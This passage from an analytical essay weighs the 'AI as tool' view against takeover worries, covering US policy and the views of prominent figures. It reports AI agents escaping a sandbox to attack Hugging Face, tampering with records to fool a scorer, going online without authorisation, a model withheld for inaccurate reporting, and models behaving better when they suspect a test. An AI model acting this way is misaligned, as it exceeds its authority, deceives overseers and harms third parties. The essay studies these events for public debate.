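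Hinton's description of the agents is similar to LeCun's. In an interview reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he said, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." But Hinton sees this as the danger. Like many safety advocates, he thinks an AI can go far beyond its makers' intentions while pursuing a goal they gave it. He gives the example of an AI that has to reduce carbon dioxide and concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A cleverer AI would understand that nobody meant this, but he thinks even a benevolent one might take control from people because this would help it get things done.

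Hinton also said that the Hugging Face agents had conspired to deceive human researchers, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. They expected it to check their work, though OpenAI wasn't running that check.

### Whether the agents had aims of their own

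These explanations run together two questions: whether the agents had aims of their own, and whether OpenAI controlled them in practice.

The evidence on the agents' aims is mixed. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
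| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials more generally | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two most common reasons served a goal set by OpenAI, which was to pass the test. Nothing here resembles a wish to dominate people, so LeCun and Zador were right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring one. But the third reason looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, because agents sought access they thought might be useful later.

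The agents showed little interest in preserving themselves. Some risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs early, so that others could learn something about the scorer. This does not necessarily refute Russell, because his coffee robot protects itself only to finish its task, and many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already lost their chance to pass. One reasoned that its own utility might be close to zero, which made sacrifice "rational". An agent with a good chance of success might have chosen differently.

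The aim of helping other agents is harder to trace to OpenAI's instructions, since the task didn't mention other agents. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when it gave them a tool for doing so, and it believes the habit spread to situations where it hadn't provided one. If so, the aim came from OpenAI's training, but nobody there chose it. Whether to call the aim the system's own is partly a matter of definition. For safety, it matters more that OpenAI didn't know about the habit until it caused trouble.

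One experiment suggests that the agents had no fixed drive to break into systems. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task, then measured again after giving it the instructions and surrounding software that customers' versions have. In preliminary results, the rate could fall more than 100-fold. A deep-seated aim would probably not disappear so easily, so this is good evidence for the view that the problem is one of engineering.

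### Whether OpenAI controlled them

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with 机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), which describes a second escape in September.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | Agents were using a message board again in June. |
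| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the hacking test. | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared service. | OpenAI closed that route and resumed hacking tests on July 7. |
| July 19 | A new alert led staff to connect the agents with the Hugging Face attack the next day. | OpenAI stopped the test, a week after the worst of the attack. |
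| September 20 | An alarm went off about 12 minutes after another agent first got a reply from the internet. | The automatic shutdown failed, and training continued for two and a half hours. |

Much of this supports LeCun. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. LeCun complains that AI companies don't understand cybersecurity, and an OpenAI safety researcher named this as a main reason AI might do great harm. However, the agents got out by finding a previously unknown flaw, so following a checklist would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

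The September incident is harder for LeCun and Jordan to explain, because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. Its task was to work out who had written a blog post, which an ordinary user might request. When the search tool OpenAI provided didn't find the answer, the agent found its own way onto the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI said the task had not authorised this and classed it as misalignment.

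OpenAI had also tightened its security after July, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades had proved insufficient. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) had covered another set of cases days before the September escape. The delay described in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) came from a faulty shutdown system and staff confusion about whether it had worked, so the agent didn't have to resist anyone to keep running.

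Even if LeCun is completely right that the agents did what OpenAI asked, they still broke into another company, so obedience isn't enough for control. The people in charge also have to foresee which harmful shortcuts a goal leaves open, or build a sandbox that contains the agents when they fail to. OpenAI's designers are not stupid, yet their safeguards failed twice in under three months. In 2019, LeCun thought only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out the necessary safeguards.

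A defender of the tool view can still say that AI *would* stay under control if companies did their work properly. This may be true, but it is a weaker claim than saying that AI *does* stay under control, and it reassures the public less. According to 박, LeCun also told his audience in Seoul that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. The summer's events are consistent with that, since Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out. But this argument holds only while the agents' abilities are limited, and those abilities are improving quickly.

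### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of safety tests

Safety tests give more systematic evidence than incidents. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Astra had been due to power ChatGPT the following month. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

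LeCun could fairly count this as a success for ordinary engineering, because tests found a fault and the company accepted a commercial cost to avoid shipping it. But the newer model was worse than the older one, so newer models aren't automatically easier to control. Withholding a model also protects only its potential users. The main model in the July attack was never meant for release, and the September agent was still in training.

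Even a model that rarely breaks the rules in tests could cause trouble, because companies run very large numbers of agents. OpenAI's July test involved tens of thousands of agents, and hundreds of them used discoveries that a few had shared.

A good result can also mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a model breaks the rules in 2% of test scenarios. Let s be the share of scenarios in which it suspects a test, a its violation rate when it does, and b its violation rate when it doesn't. Then

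overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If the model always behaved well when suspicious, its overall 2% rate of bad behavior would come entirely from cases where it wasn't suspicious. Its rate in those cases would be 4% if it were suspicious half the time, and 20% if it were suspicious 90% of the time. But the rate could equally well be 2% whether or not the model is suspicious. When a model is nearly always suspicious, the overall rate is very weak evidence of how it behaves when it isn't.

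A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. The agents in July knew they were in an evaluation and cheated to pass it. They believed OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, whereas a model that suspects an alignment test has reason to expect that good behaviour will score better. Researchers therefore need to know what a model thinks a test measures, as well as whether it has noticed the test.

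### What would count against each explanation

LeCun's explanation could easily become impossible to refute, because every escape shows that the sandbox had a leak. Engineers could make it testable by defining a good sandbox in advance. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced on October 23 that the company had rebuilt its containment, used its strongest models to attack it, and resumed training, which provides an opportunity for such a test. If independent security experts judged such a system sound and agents still got out, LeCun's view that these incidents are entirely preventable would look much weaker. Frequent violations by agents running with all the safeguards of a finished product would also count against it.

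If the incidents happened because OpenAI encouraged its agents, as Jordan charges, they should mostly stop when nobody asks the agents to hack. The September escape already counts against that. His broader charge of bad engineering would be in doubt if companies with much stricter practices had just as many incidents.

The safety advocates' explanation would lose support if violations fell as models became more capable, including in situations the models couldn't distinguish from ordinary use. It would also be weaker if correcting the faulty rewards in training removed the violations almost completely. Agents that kept pursuing a goal after people cancelled the task, or that tried to prevent a shutdown, would be strong evidence for it.

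## AI as a tool in US government policy

Senior officials in the Trump administration describe AI as a tool, and they can turn that view into national policy. They want American companies to build AI faster than China does, and they have resisted rules aimed specifically at preventing a loss of control over it. They defend these positions mostly with claims about China, the cost of regulation and their opponents' motives, and say little about how advanced AI will behave.

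### Vance and the sabre

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

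Vance ended by describing a sabre he had held the day before, which once belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He called such weapons "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". He said people might think of AI as dangerous too, but holding back on it would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began.

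A sabre has no aims, so Vance's comparison implies that the danger of AI comes from whoever is using it. This fits a risk he took seriously, that of authoritarian governments using stolen AI for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. But whether AI, like a sabre, does nothing on its own is the point in dispute, and Vance gave no reason to think so. An AI agent can work for hours on steps that nobody chose, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

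Vance was more definite about jobs, saying that AI "will never replace human beings" and that almost all of its most immediate uses supplement people's work. That claim has little to do with takeover, since a perfectly obedient AI could still put millions of people out of work. He also said that AI can't take off unless the world builds the energy infrastructure to support it, which is close to Hotz's point about physical delay. But Vance concluded that governments should build it quickly, not that a shortage of electricity would keep anyone safe.

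Vance's best-known argument was that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, agreed in *Reflections on VP Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit* that people should be wary of industry capture, and said he had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his policy views more seriously. But he pointed out that big technology companies are not the only ones warning of serious risks in the near future. Vance's question is worth asking about any bill, though the answer doesn't show whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true.

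Vance conceded in Paris that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window", "but focus matters". Brundage thought this was in some respects stronger than the leaked summit statement, because Vance at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about.

Vance conceded more that May in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, an interview in Rome with the columnist Douthat (2025). He did not dismiss the idea of a pause if AI began to escape human control, but he worried that a pause might harm America in an arms race with China. He was treating loss of control as at least conceivable, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier comparison of AI to a sabre, since a sabre can't escape anyone's control.

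He talked about China again on Glenn Beck's radio show. According to Blaze Media, he said he didn't want to meet the Chinese on a future battlefield with muskets while they had M-16s. He thought America was ahead, but added that "no one who says we're way ahead should be believed".

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV devoted much of his first encyclical to warnings about unrestrained AI and urged restraint that would not stop progress. Vice President Vance said that what he had read sounded "very profound" (Political Wire, *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound*, 2026). Vance's praise committed him to very little, but it was very different from Trump's reaction to similar warnings in September.

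### What the AI Action Plan leaves out

The administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reproduces much of the text with staff comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

In the introduction, the administration says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and must win it, as it won the space race. It expects AI to bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It calls AI systems "essential tools" that must be trustworthy, and says they will complement American workers, not replace them.

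The plan does not discuss AGI or superintelligence, and it has no policy for a system that people can no longer control. Within days, a writer in Insurance Journal (2025) complained about the first omission, arguing that AGI and superintelligence would make it even harder to understand how AI systems reach their results.

The administration acknowledges in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes any specific system hard to predict. It therefore proposes a research programme, led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness against attack. Several departments would also organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency, security flaws and "use control".

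AI safety advocates want much of the same research, but the administration justifies it on military grounds. Commanders can't rely on an unpredictable system when lives are at stake, so understanding AI better would let the armed forces use it more fully. The findings would still be useful for preventing a loss of control. But the plan funds this research without limiting AI development, so companies could go on building more powerful systems even if the research failed.

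The administration also expects the most powerful models to create new national security risks soon, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for these risks in partnership with their developers. CNAS researcher Caleb Withers notes that CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute, and that it was unclear at first whether it would survive under Trump.

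CAISI's other job is to examine foreign AI for hidden backdoors and "other malicious behavior". Most of these dangers involve hostile people, such as a terrorist who uses an American model or a foreign developer who tampers with one. Much less of the plan deals with bad behaviour that a well-meaning American developer trains into a model by accident. A year later, OpenAI discovered that it had done this.

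The administration promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks" and wants government agencies to prepare for AI failures that affect critical services. Janet Egan of CNAS welcomed this, citing nuclear energy, where a couple of major incidents undid decades of progress. Her comparison gives accelerationists their own reason to care about safety, because one serious accident could turn the public against the whole industry.

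### Clark's creature and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, attacked the tool view in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he published in October 2025. Clark (2025) recalled that as a child he saw frightening shapes in the dark, then turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find that the creatures are real. He complained that some people were spending tremendous sums to persuade the public that AI is "just a tool", when in his view it is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

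Clark gave several reasons. Developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so the results can be too complicated for anyone to fully explain. In tests, Anthropic's latest model had shown more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew what it was. AI was also starting to write parts of the software for its successors, and he couldn't rule out that a future system would want a say in how people designed such systems. He added that none of this depended on whether AI is conscious.

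His best example was from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI. Researchers there trained an AI to steer a boat in a video game race and rewarded it for its score. The boat kept going round in circles to hit the same high-scoring barrel, crashing into walls and catching fire, and never finished the race.

The boat was an early case of reward hacking, the term OpenAI used for its agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack ten years later. It did not require a wish to dominate or much intelligence. But LeCun could use the boat as an example too, because the fault was a badly chosen reward in a small system, the researchers noticed it, and it did no harm outside the game.

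Calling AI a "creature" goes further than this evidence supports, since the weather and chemical plants can be unpredictable without being alive or wanting anything. But the administration had already agreed with Clark's narrower claim that AI is not "a simple and predictable machine". Three months earlier, it had written in the Action Plan that specific systems are hard to predict. Sacks co-wrote that plan, so he and Clark disagreed less about how well people understand AI than about what to do until they understand it better.

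Sacks did not argue about any of this in his published reply. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and called it mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. Regulatory capture means that a company bends its industry's rules to its own advantage. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

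Sacks's suspicion has some basis. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misaligned systems, and a large company can afford that reporting more easily than a startup can. Lawmakers could mostly solve that problem by exempting small developers. Even if Anthropic did want to hold back its rivals, Clark's example of the boat that went round in circles would still be true. Clark had also questioned his opponents' motives, when he said people were spending money to get the public to turn off the light and go back to sleep.

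### September 2026

The dispute became much more heated after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, 2026). On September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay proposing a slowdown, which Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed. Two days later, technology shares slumped as investors worried that companies would spend less. Nvidia, which makes the chips that run most advanced AI, fell 3.4%.

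That same day, Trump phoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was speaking on stage in Los Angeles and put the call on speaker. Trump said "the robots will not be taking over" and that AI wouldn't be taking over the rest of the world either. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The whole thing is a hoax." Trump also said that resistance to AI played into the hands of people who didn't want it to happen, who could be "political people" or China. He called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years".

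Trump gave no reason why AI couldn't take over. The word "hoax" also implies that the people giving warnings know they are false, which doesn't fit the facts very well. Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable AI companies. Amodei called for slower development while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. He could have had a commercial motive, since a slowdown might have helped Anthropic keep its position near the front of the race. That would be a reason to examine his proposal closely, but it wouldn't show that he had invented the danger.

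Huang was more careful than Trump. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said that companies should take whistleblowers seriously. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science", and thought the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. He said AI companies should pause or pace their work "if they feel that their ...".

That is a real concession, but the company has to notice that it has lost control, and OpenAI let its hacking test continue after an early alert. A company that pauses alone also loses ground to competitors that don't. Scribner points out that Huang has his own interest in the matter, because Nvidia depends on the continued growth of AI. Days earlier, Huang had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity could bring business to the security industry, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?"

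Sacks, by then a former AI czar who still advised Trump, told CBS News that AI developers were responsible for making sure their technology is safe. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in the interview, published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

The administration also had a broader target, effective altruism (EA). The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks said groups linked to EA were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher rules that could handicap the United States against its rivals. Scribner (2026) collected these remarks in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained that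 people had used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to try to "strong arm" the military into submission. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described a coordinated effort to make effective altruists the enemy.

The following week, a memo by one of Trump's outside political advisers began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claimed that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds before Americans. He or she also named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network, although Amodei has insisted he is not a member. Torres has attacked some of the same beliefs from a very different political position.

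The claim about influence is partly true, because organisations linked to EA have funded AI safety research for years. But their money also helped build the AI industry. Scribner notes that one of them reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. EA also does not explain everyone who wanted to slow down in September, when the heads of several competing companies took that position.

According to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026), opponents of regulation used the campaign to try to discredit public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation, and officials feared that a slowdown could sink the stock market. The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured many people, as a Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

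### Which arguments are about machines

Officials often make several arguments at once, so it helps to ask which of them would fail if takeover were a real danger.

| Claim | Speaker | Subject | Could it still be true if takeover were a real danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is like a sabre, and the danger lies in whose hands it is in. | Vance | Machines | No |
| Big companies may want safety rules for their own benefit. | Vance | Motives and regulation | Yes |
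| A pause might leave America behind China. | Vance | China | Yes |
| Anthropic uses fear to shape regulation. | Sacks | Motives | Yes |
| Robots and AI will not take over. | Trump | Machines | No |
| Resistance to AI helps political opponents or China. | Trump | Motives and China | Yes |
| The push for AI safety comes from a dystopian ideology. | Michael | Motives | Yes |
| Tougher rules could handicap the United States. | Sacks | Regulation and China | Yes |

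Only two of the eight claims are about machines. One is a comparison and the other is an assertion without support. Sacks's earlier argument about close competition between AI companies is better because it includes a testable prediction.

The other six claims could still be good reasons to oppose a particular law, because a proposed remedy for a real danger can be useless, expensive or harmful. But someone who relies on these claims has to weigh the remedy's drawbacks against the size of the danger, and Trump avoids this by calling the danger a hoax.

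### From "tool" to ordinary liability

Sacks says that safety is up to developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the July attack. Both remarks fit an argument that officials seldom spell out:

1. AI is a tool and has no aims of its own.
2. When a tool causes harm, the people who made it or used it are responsible.
3. The law already deals with such people, mainly by making them pay for the damage.
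4. So the government doesn't need a special regime for loss of control.

This works fairly well for an incident like the one in July. The victim was a company that could sue, the damage was limited, and OpenAI could afford to pay for it. But Hugging Face did not know whom to hold responsible until OpenAI came forward. A less honest company, or a criminal running a downloaded model, might never have done so.

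Liability works less well for very large disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Let c be the cost of a precaution, d the amount by which it lowers the probability of a disaster, H the harm from the disaster and A the value of everything the company could lose. Then

the precaution is worthwhile for society if d × H > c

the precaution is worthwhile for the company if d × min(H, A) > c

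Suppose, hypothetically, that spending $2 billion would cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Society would gain $10 billion on average, five times the cost. A company worth $1 trillion could lose only that much, so the precaution would save it just $1 billion on average, and it would do better financially by skipping it. Its managers might still take the precaution out of conscience or concern for their reputation. The government could also make AI companies buy insurance, but that would itself be a special rule. After a successful takeover, there might be no court left to award damages.

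A government that relies on liability also has a reason to keep it strong. In the Action Plan, the administration orders a review of all the investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began under President Biden, to ensure that they don't "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". Officials are also to review past orders against companies and look for any the commission could change or cancel. The review doesn't affect private lawsuits, and its effect depends heavily on how officials interpret "unduly", but it tends to weaken the liability that the argument relies on.

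The plan also recommends that agencies consider limiting AI-related funding for states with burdensome AI regulations, though the administration says it won't interfere with "prudent laws". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS reads this as a second attempt at the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress had just rejected.

The larger problem is that a tool may still need special regulation. Airliners, prescription drugs, explosives and nuclear power stations have no aims of their own, yet governments require a licence or official approval for all of them. LeCun's favourite comparison is with jet engines, and a regulator has to certify a new jet engine before an airline can carry passengers with it. Governments impose these requirements because a failure could kill many people, money can't undo the damage, and inspectors can often find faults beforehand. They can judge AI by the same criteria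 without deciding whether it is a tool or a creature.

The administration accepts this reasoning elsewhere in the same plan for synthetic DNA and chips, which are both clearly tools. It wants every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check their customers, in case somebody tries to make a dangerous virus. It asks for enforcement because it doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. It also wants tighter export controls on the equipment for making advanced chips, and is interested in features that would reveal where the chips are.

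Opponents of licensing have better arguments than calling AI a tool, and these would be just as serious if AI had aims of its own. Nobody yet knows how to test whether a model will stay under control, and a model that detects a test may behave differently during it, so an official licence could give the public false confidence. The cost of licensing could also keep small companies out, as Vance fears, and a slow agency could delay useful products for years.

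Calling AI a tool supports relying on the regulators who already oversee fields such as medicine and finance, because they can handle most of the danger if it comes mainly from how people use AI. The Action Plan gives these regulators a role in trying out AI in their own fields. This approach would cover a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic program, but not the July attack, which came from inside a developer's own testing, before any hospital or bank had bought the system.

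Only developers can do most of the engineering that makes AI safe, so Sacks is right in one sense that safety is up to them. But the government could still check their work, as it does with aircraft makers.

### Winning a race with a tool

Officials can consistently view AI as only a tool and speak as though whoever wins the AI race wins everything. A rifle has no goals, but an army with M-16s would still beat an army with muskets. In terms of the six premises, a person can accept that superior intelligence gives decisive power and reject the idea that machines would use that power for themselves.

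However, if people expect a lead in AI to determine the balance of power between America and China, it is harder to treat AI as an ordinary tool that needs no licensing. The more decisive an advantage AI gives to whoever controls it, the more damage it could do through theft, misuse or a mistake.

Vance's musket analogy also depends on a large technological gap. More than a century of development separates muskets from M-16s. Open AI models, by comparison, were recently about four months behind the best closed ones, and Withers described Chinese open models as ahead of American ones in July 2025. A four-month lead would be decisive on a battlefield only if AI were improving extraordinarily fast. An official who says a short lead will settle the contest is therefore assuming something close to an intelligence explosion, which Sacks denies.

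The Action Plan describes a way to win the AI race that doesn't require superintelligence. The administration argues that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore wants to export American chips, models and applications together, so that allies build on American technology. American companies have won markets for operating systems and search engines in much the same way.

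But on this view, a slowdown at the frontier looks less harmful. The administration says in the plan that the obstacle to AI's full potential today is "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications". It blames slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and gives healthcare as an example. If that is right, hospitals and government departments could learn to use existing models during a six-month pause in training new ones. On exports, Egan thinks American companies focus so much on AGI that they neglect the practical applications other countries want, which leaves an opening for China.

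Officials could answer that better models are easier to adopt, or that the armed forces need the best models regardless of what hospitals do. A pause might also frighten investors, as a proposal for one did in September. These replies have some merit, but they point to drawbacks of slowing down without showing that America would lose the race.

The China argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone, which would do nothing about dangerous systems built in China and would give Chinese companies time to catch up. It is much weaker against an agreement that binds both countries, where the main difficulty is making sure neither side cheats. The location checks that the administration wants for advanced chips could help detect cheating, because a government that knows where the chips are has some idea who could be training a powerful model.

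Forlini reported that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown in September. If AI takeover is a hoax, an agreement to prevent it would be pointless and could only be a hindrance. But if Vance was right in 2025 to take the possibility seriously, such an agreement would address his worry that China would continue if the US paused.

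## Which superintelligence premises each figure accepts

LeCun and Verdon both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about zero, but LeCun expects people to stay in charge of machines, while Verdon wouldn't much mind if machines replaced people. Readers can't see this difference from their "p(doom)", the probability they give that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects experts' guesses, which run from 0% for LeCun through about 50% for Hinton to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. Each guess combines several beliefs, so readers can learn more about where people disagree by comparing their views on each of the six premises.

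### Verdon and Andreessen

Among accelerationists, Verdon comes closest to accepting the whole superintelligence view. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reports that, as Beff Jezos, he told his opponents that they claimed to be building an artificial god in the human image, while his own side was building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". The thermodynamic god stands for his theory about life and energy, and he has kept to that theory. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a long interview from July 2026, includes about 23 minutes on the physics behind e/acc.

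Verdon qualifies some of the premises. His interview with Reason is about decentralisation and a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American right to own guns. People would need their own AI for protection only if AI gave its owners real power, so Verdon seems to accept part of the fifth premise while denying that one system must end up with all the power. He also co-founded Extropic, a company pursuing analog computing, which suggests that he doesn't regard today's hardware as the best route to superintelligence.

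Marc Andreessen is harder to place because his two best-known texts seem to point in different directions. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it treats AI as the wrong kind of thing. He argued that animals have goals because evolution made them fight to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI isn't alive, doesn't want anything, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported his view that AI may be the most powerful technology ever invented but is still just a "technical development".

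The part about evolution is close to LeCun's argument. The step from "not alive" to "has no goals" is weaker. A chess program isn't alive, but anyone who plays against it should expect it to keep trying for checkmate. OpenAI's agents weren't alive either when they accessed another company's computers to get a passing score. Safety advocates' argument only requires AI to have goals in this sense.

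The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on Andreessen's essay, complained that Andreessen treats AI as an ordinary program when discussing its dangers but calls it "infinitely compassionate" when describing the tutor that every child will have. Andreessen could reply that a tutor can behave patiently without feeling anything, but the same reasoning allows for a machine that behaves dangerously without feelings.

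He also asked what evidence could prove the safety advocates wrong. That was a fair complaint in 2023, because most of their arguments were about systems nobody had built. Experiments and incidents involving AI agents have since produced evidence that both sides can check.

Four months after the essay, Andreessen sounded much more like Verdon in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which listed Verdon's account, @BasedBeffJezos, first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Andreessen endorsed accelerationism by name, predicted an "intelligence takeoff", and wanted to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop to "drive them both to infinity". He thought the population could easily reach 50 billion, and then far more as people settled other planets. He wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder, and listed "existential risk" first among the names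 for a campaign to demoralise society.

Andreessen's list of saints is weak evidence of what he believes, because it also includes Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell and the fictional John Galt. His description of the takeoff is more useful. He expects intelligence to rise as more smart people join the economy, as people and machines combine in companies and networks, and as AI makes both more capable. Unlike Good's intelligence explosion, this process involves people throughout, and Andreessen insists that they will "always be the masters of technology".

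The two texts are mostly compatible, because a tool with no aims could still make its owners enormously more capable. Andreessen shares Verdon's enthusiasm for endless growth, but he wants it for human beings and writes that "All the machines work for us." Verdon has no special attachment to biological bodies. Andreessen also describes the future he expects as neither utopia nor apocalypse.

Marc Andreessen's statements in 2026 fit this reading. *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (a16z, 2026), a summary of a podcast by his own investment firm, reports that he thinks utopians and "doomers" both expect change too quickly, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), a summary of his conversation with Joe Rogan, presents AI mainly as an aid to human thinking. He made a similar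 argument in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), saying that AI would expand human capability instead of replacing it.

But he also told Rogan that AGI had already arrived, saying "We crossed that about 3 months ago" (Hale, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*, June 2026). ForkLog's *Bots Manage Bots* notes that he meant the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and didn't appeal to any scientific definition of AGI. His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in people believing that AI is both this capable and safe. His position is still coherent, because someone can believe both that machines already match people and that they have no aims of their own.

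### Doubters who are not accelerationists

Michael I. Jordan goes further than Andreessen or LeCun because he doubts the idea of superintelligence itself. When Cerf suggested that Jordan considered the concept absurd, Jordan instead called it "a science-fiction term". He doesn't mind people discussing science fiction, but he thinks it becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate.

Jordan summarised Hinton's case for superintelligence as a chain of claims:

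1. Researchers have worked out how the brain learns.
2. They can reproduce this in silicon.
3. They can then make as many copies as they like.
4. The copies can pool what they learn, which leads to exponential growth and superintelligence.

He told Cerf that none of these steps was credible. His doubt about the brain is well supported, since neuroscientists are far from understanding it fully. But AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of the same model, and a lesson trained into that model is available to every copy. Hinton's argument also doesn't need the first claim, because a machine can learn well without learning as the brain does. The more doubtful claim is that pooling lessons produces growth that keeps speeding up.

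Jordan has a deeper objection, which predates ChatGPT. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote, criticised the vision of autonomous systems that outperform people in more and more fields. It argued that intelligence is social, so a contest between one machine and one person measures the wrong thing. On this view, a scientist's achievements depend on colleagues, instruments and institutions, and a machine can't surpass all of that by beating the scientist in a test. This is a good reason to distrust single scores of intelligence. It is less effective as an argument against superintelligence in a large group of AI agents that divide up work and share discoveries, because such a group would be social too.

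This does not make Jordan an accelerationist. The 2021 paper called the pursuit of autonomous systems "unproductive and dangerous", partly because it concentrates power in an engineering elite. He welcomes companies' efforts to put AI to use but has dismissed AI companies' calls for a slowdown as theatre.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also reject the usual picture of superintelligence, but they don't want an AI race. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, presents an alternative to both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, which they think treat it almost as a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant.

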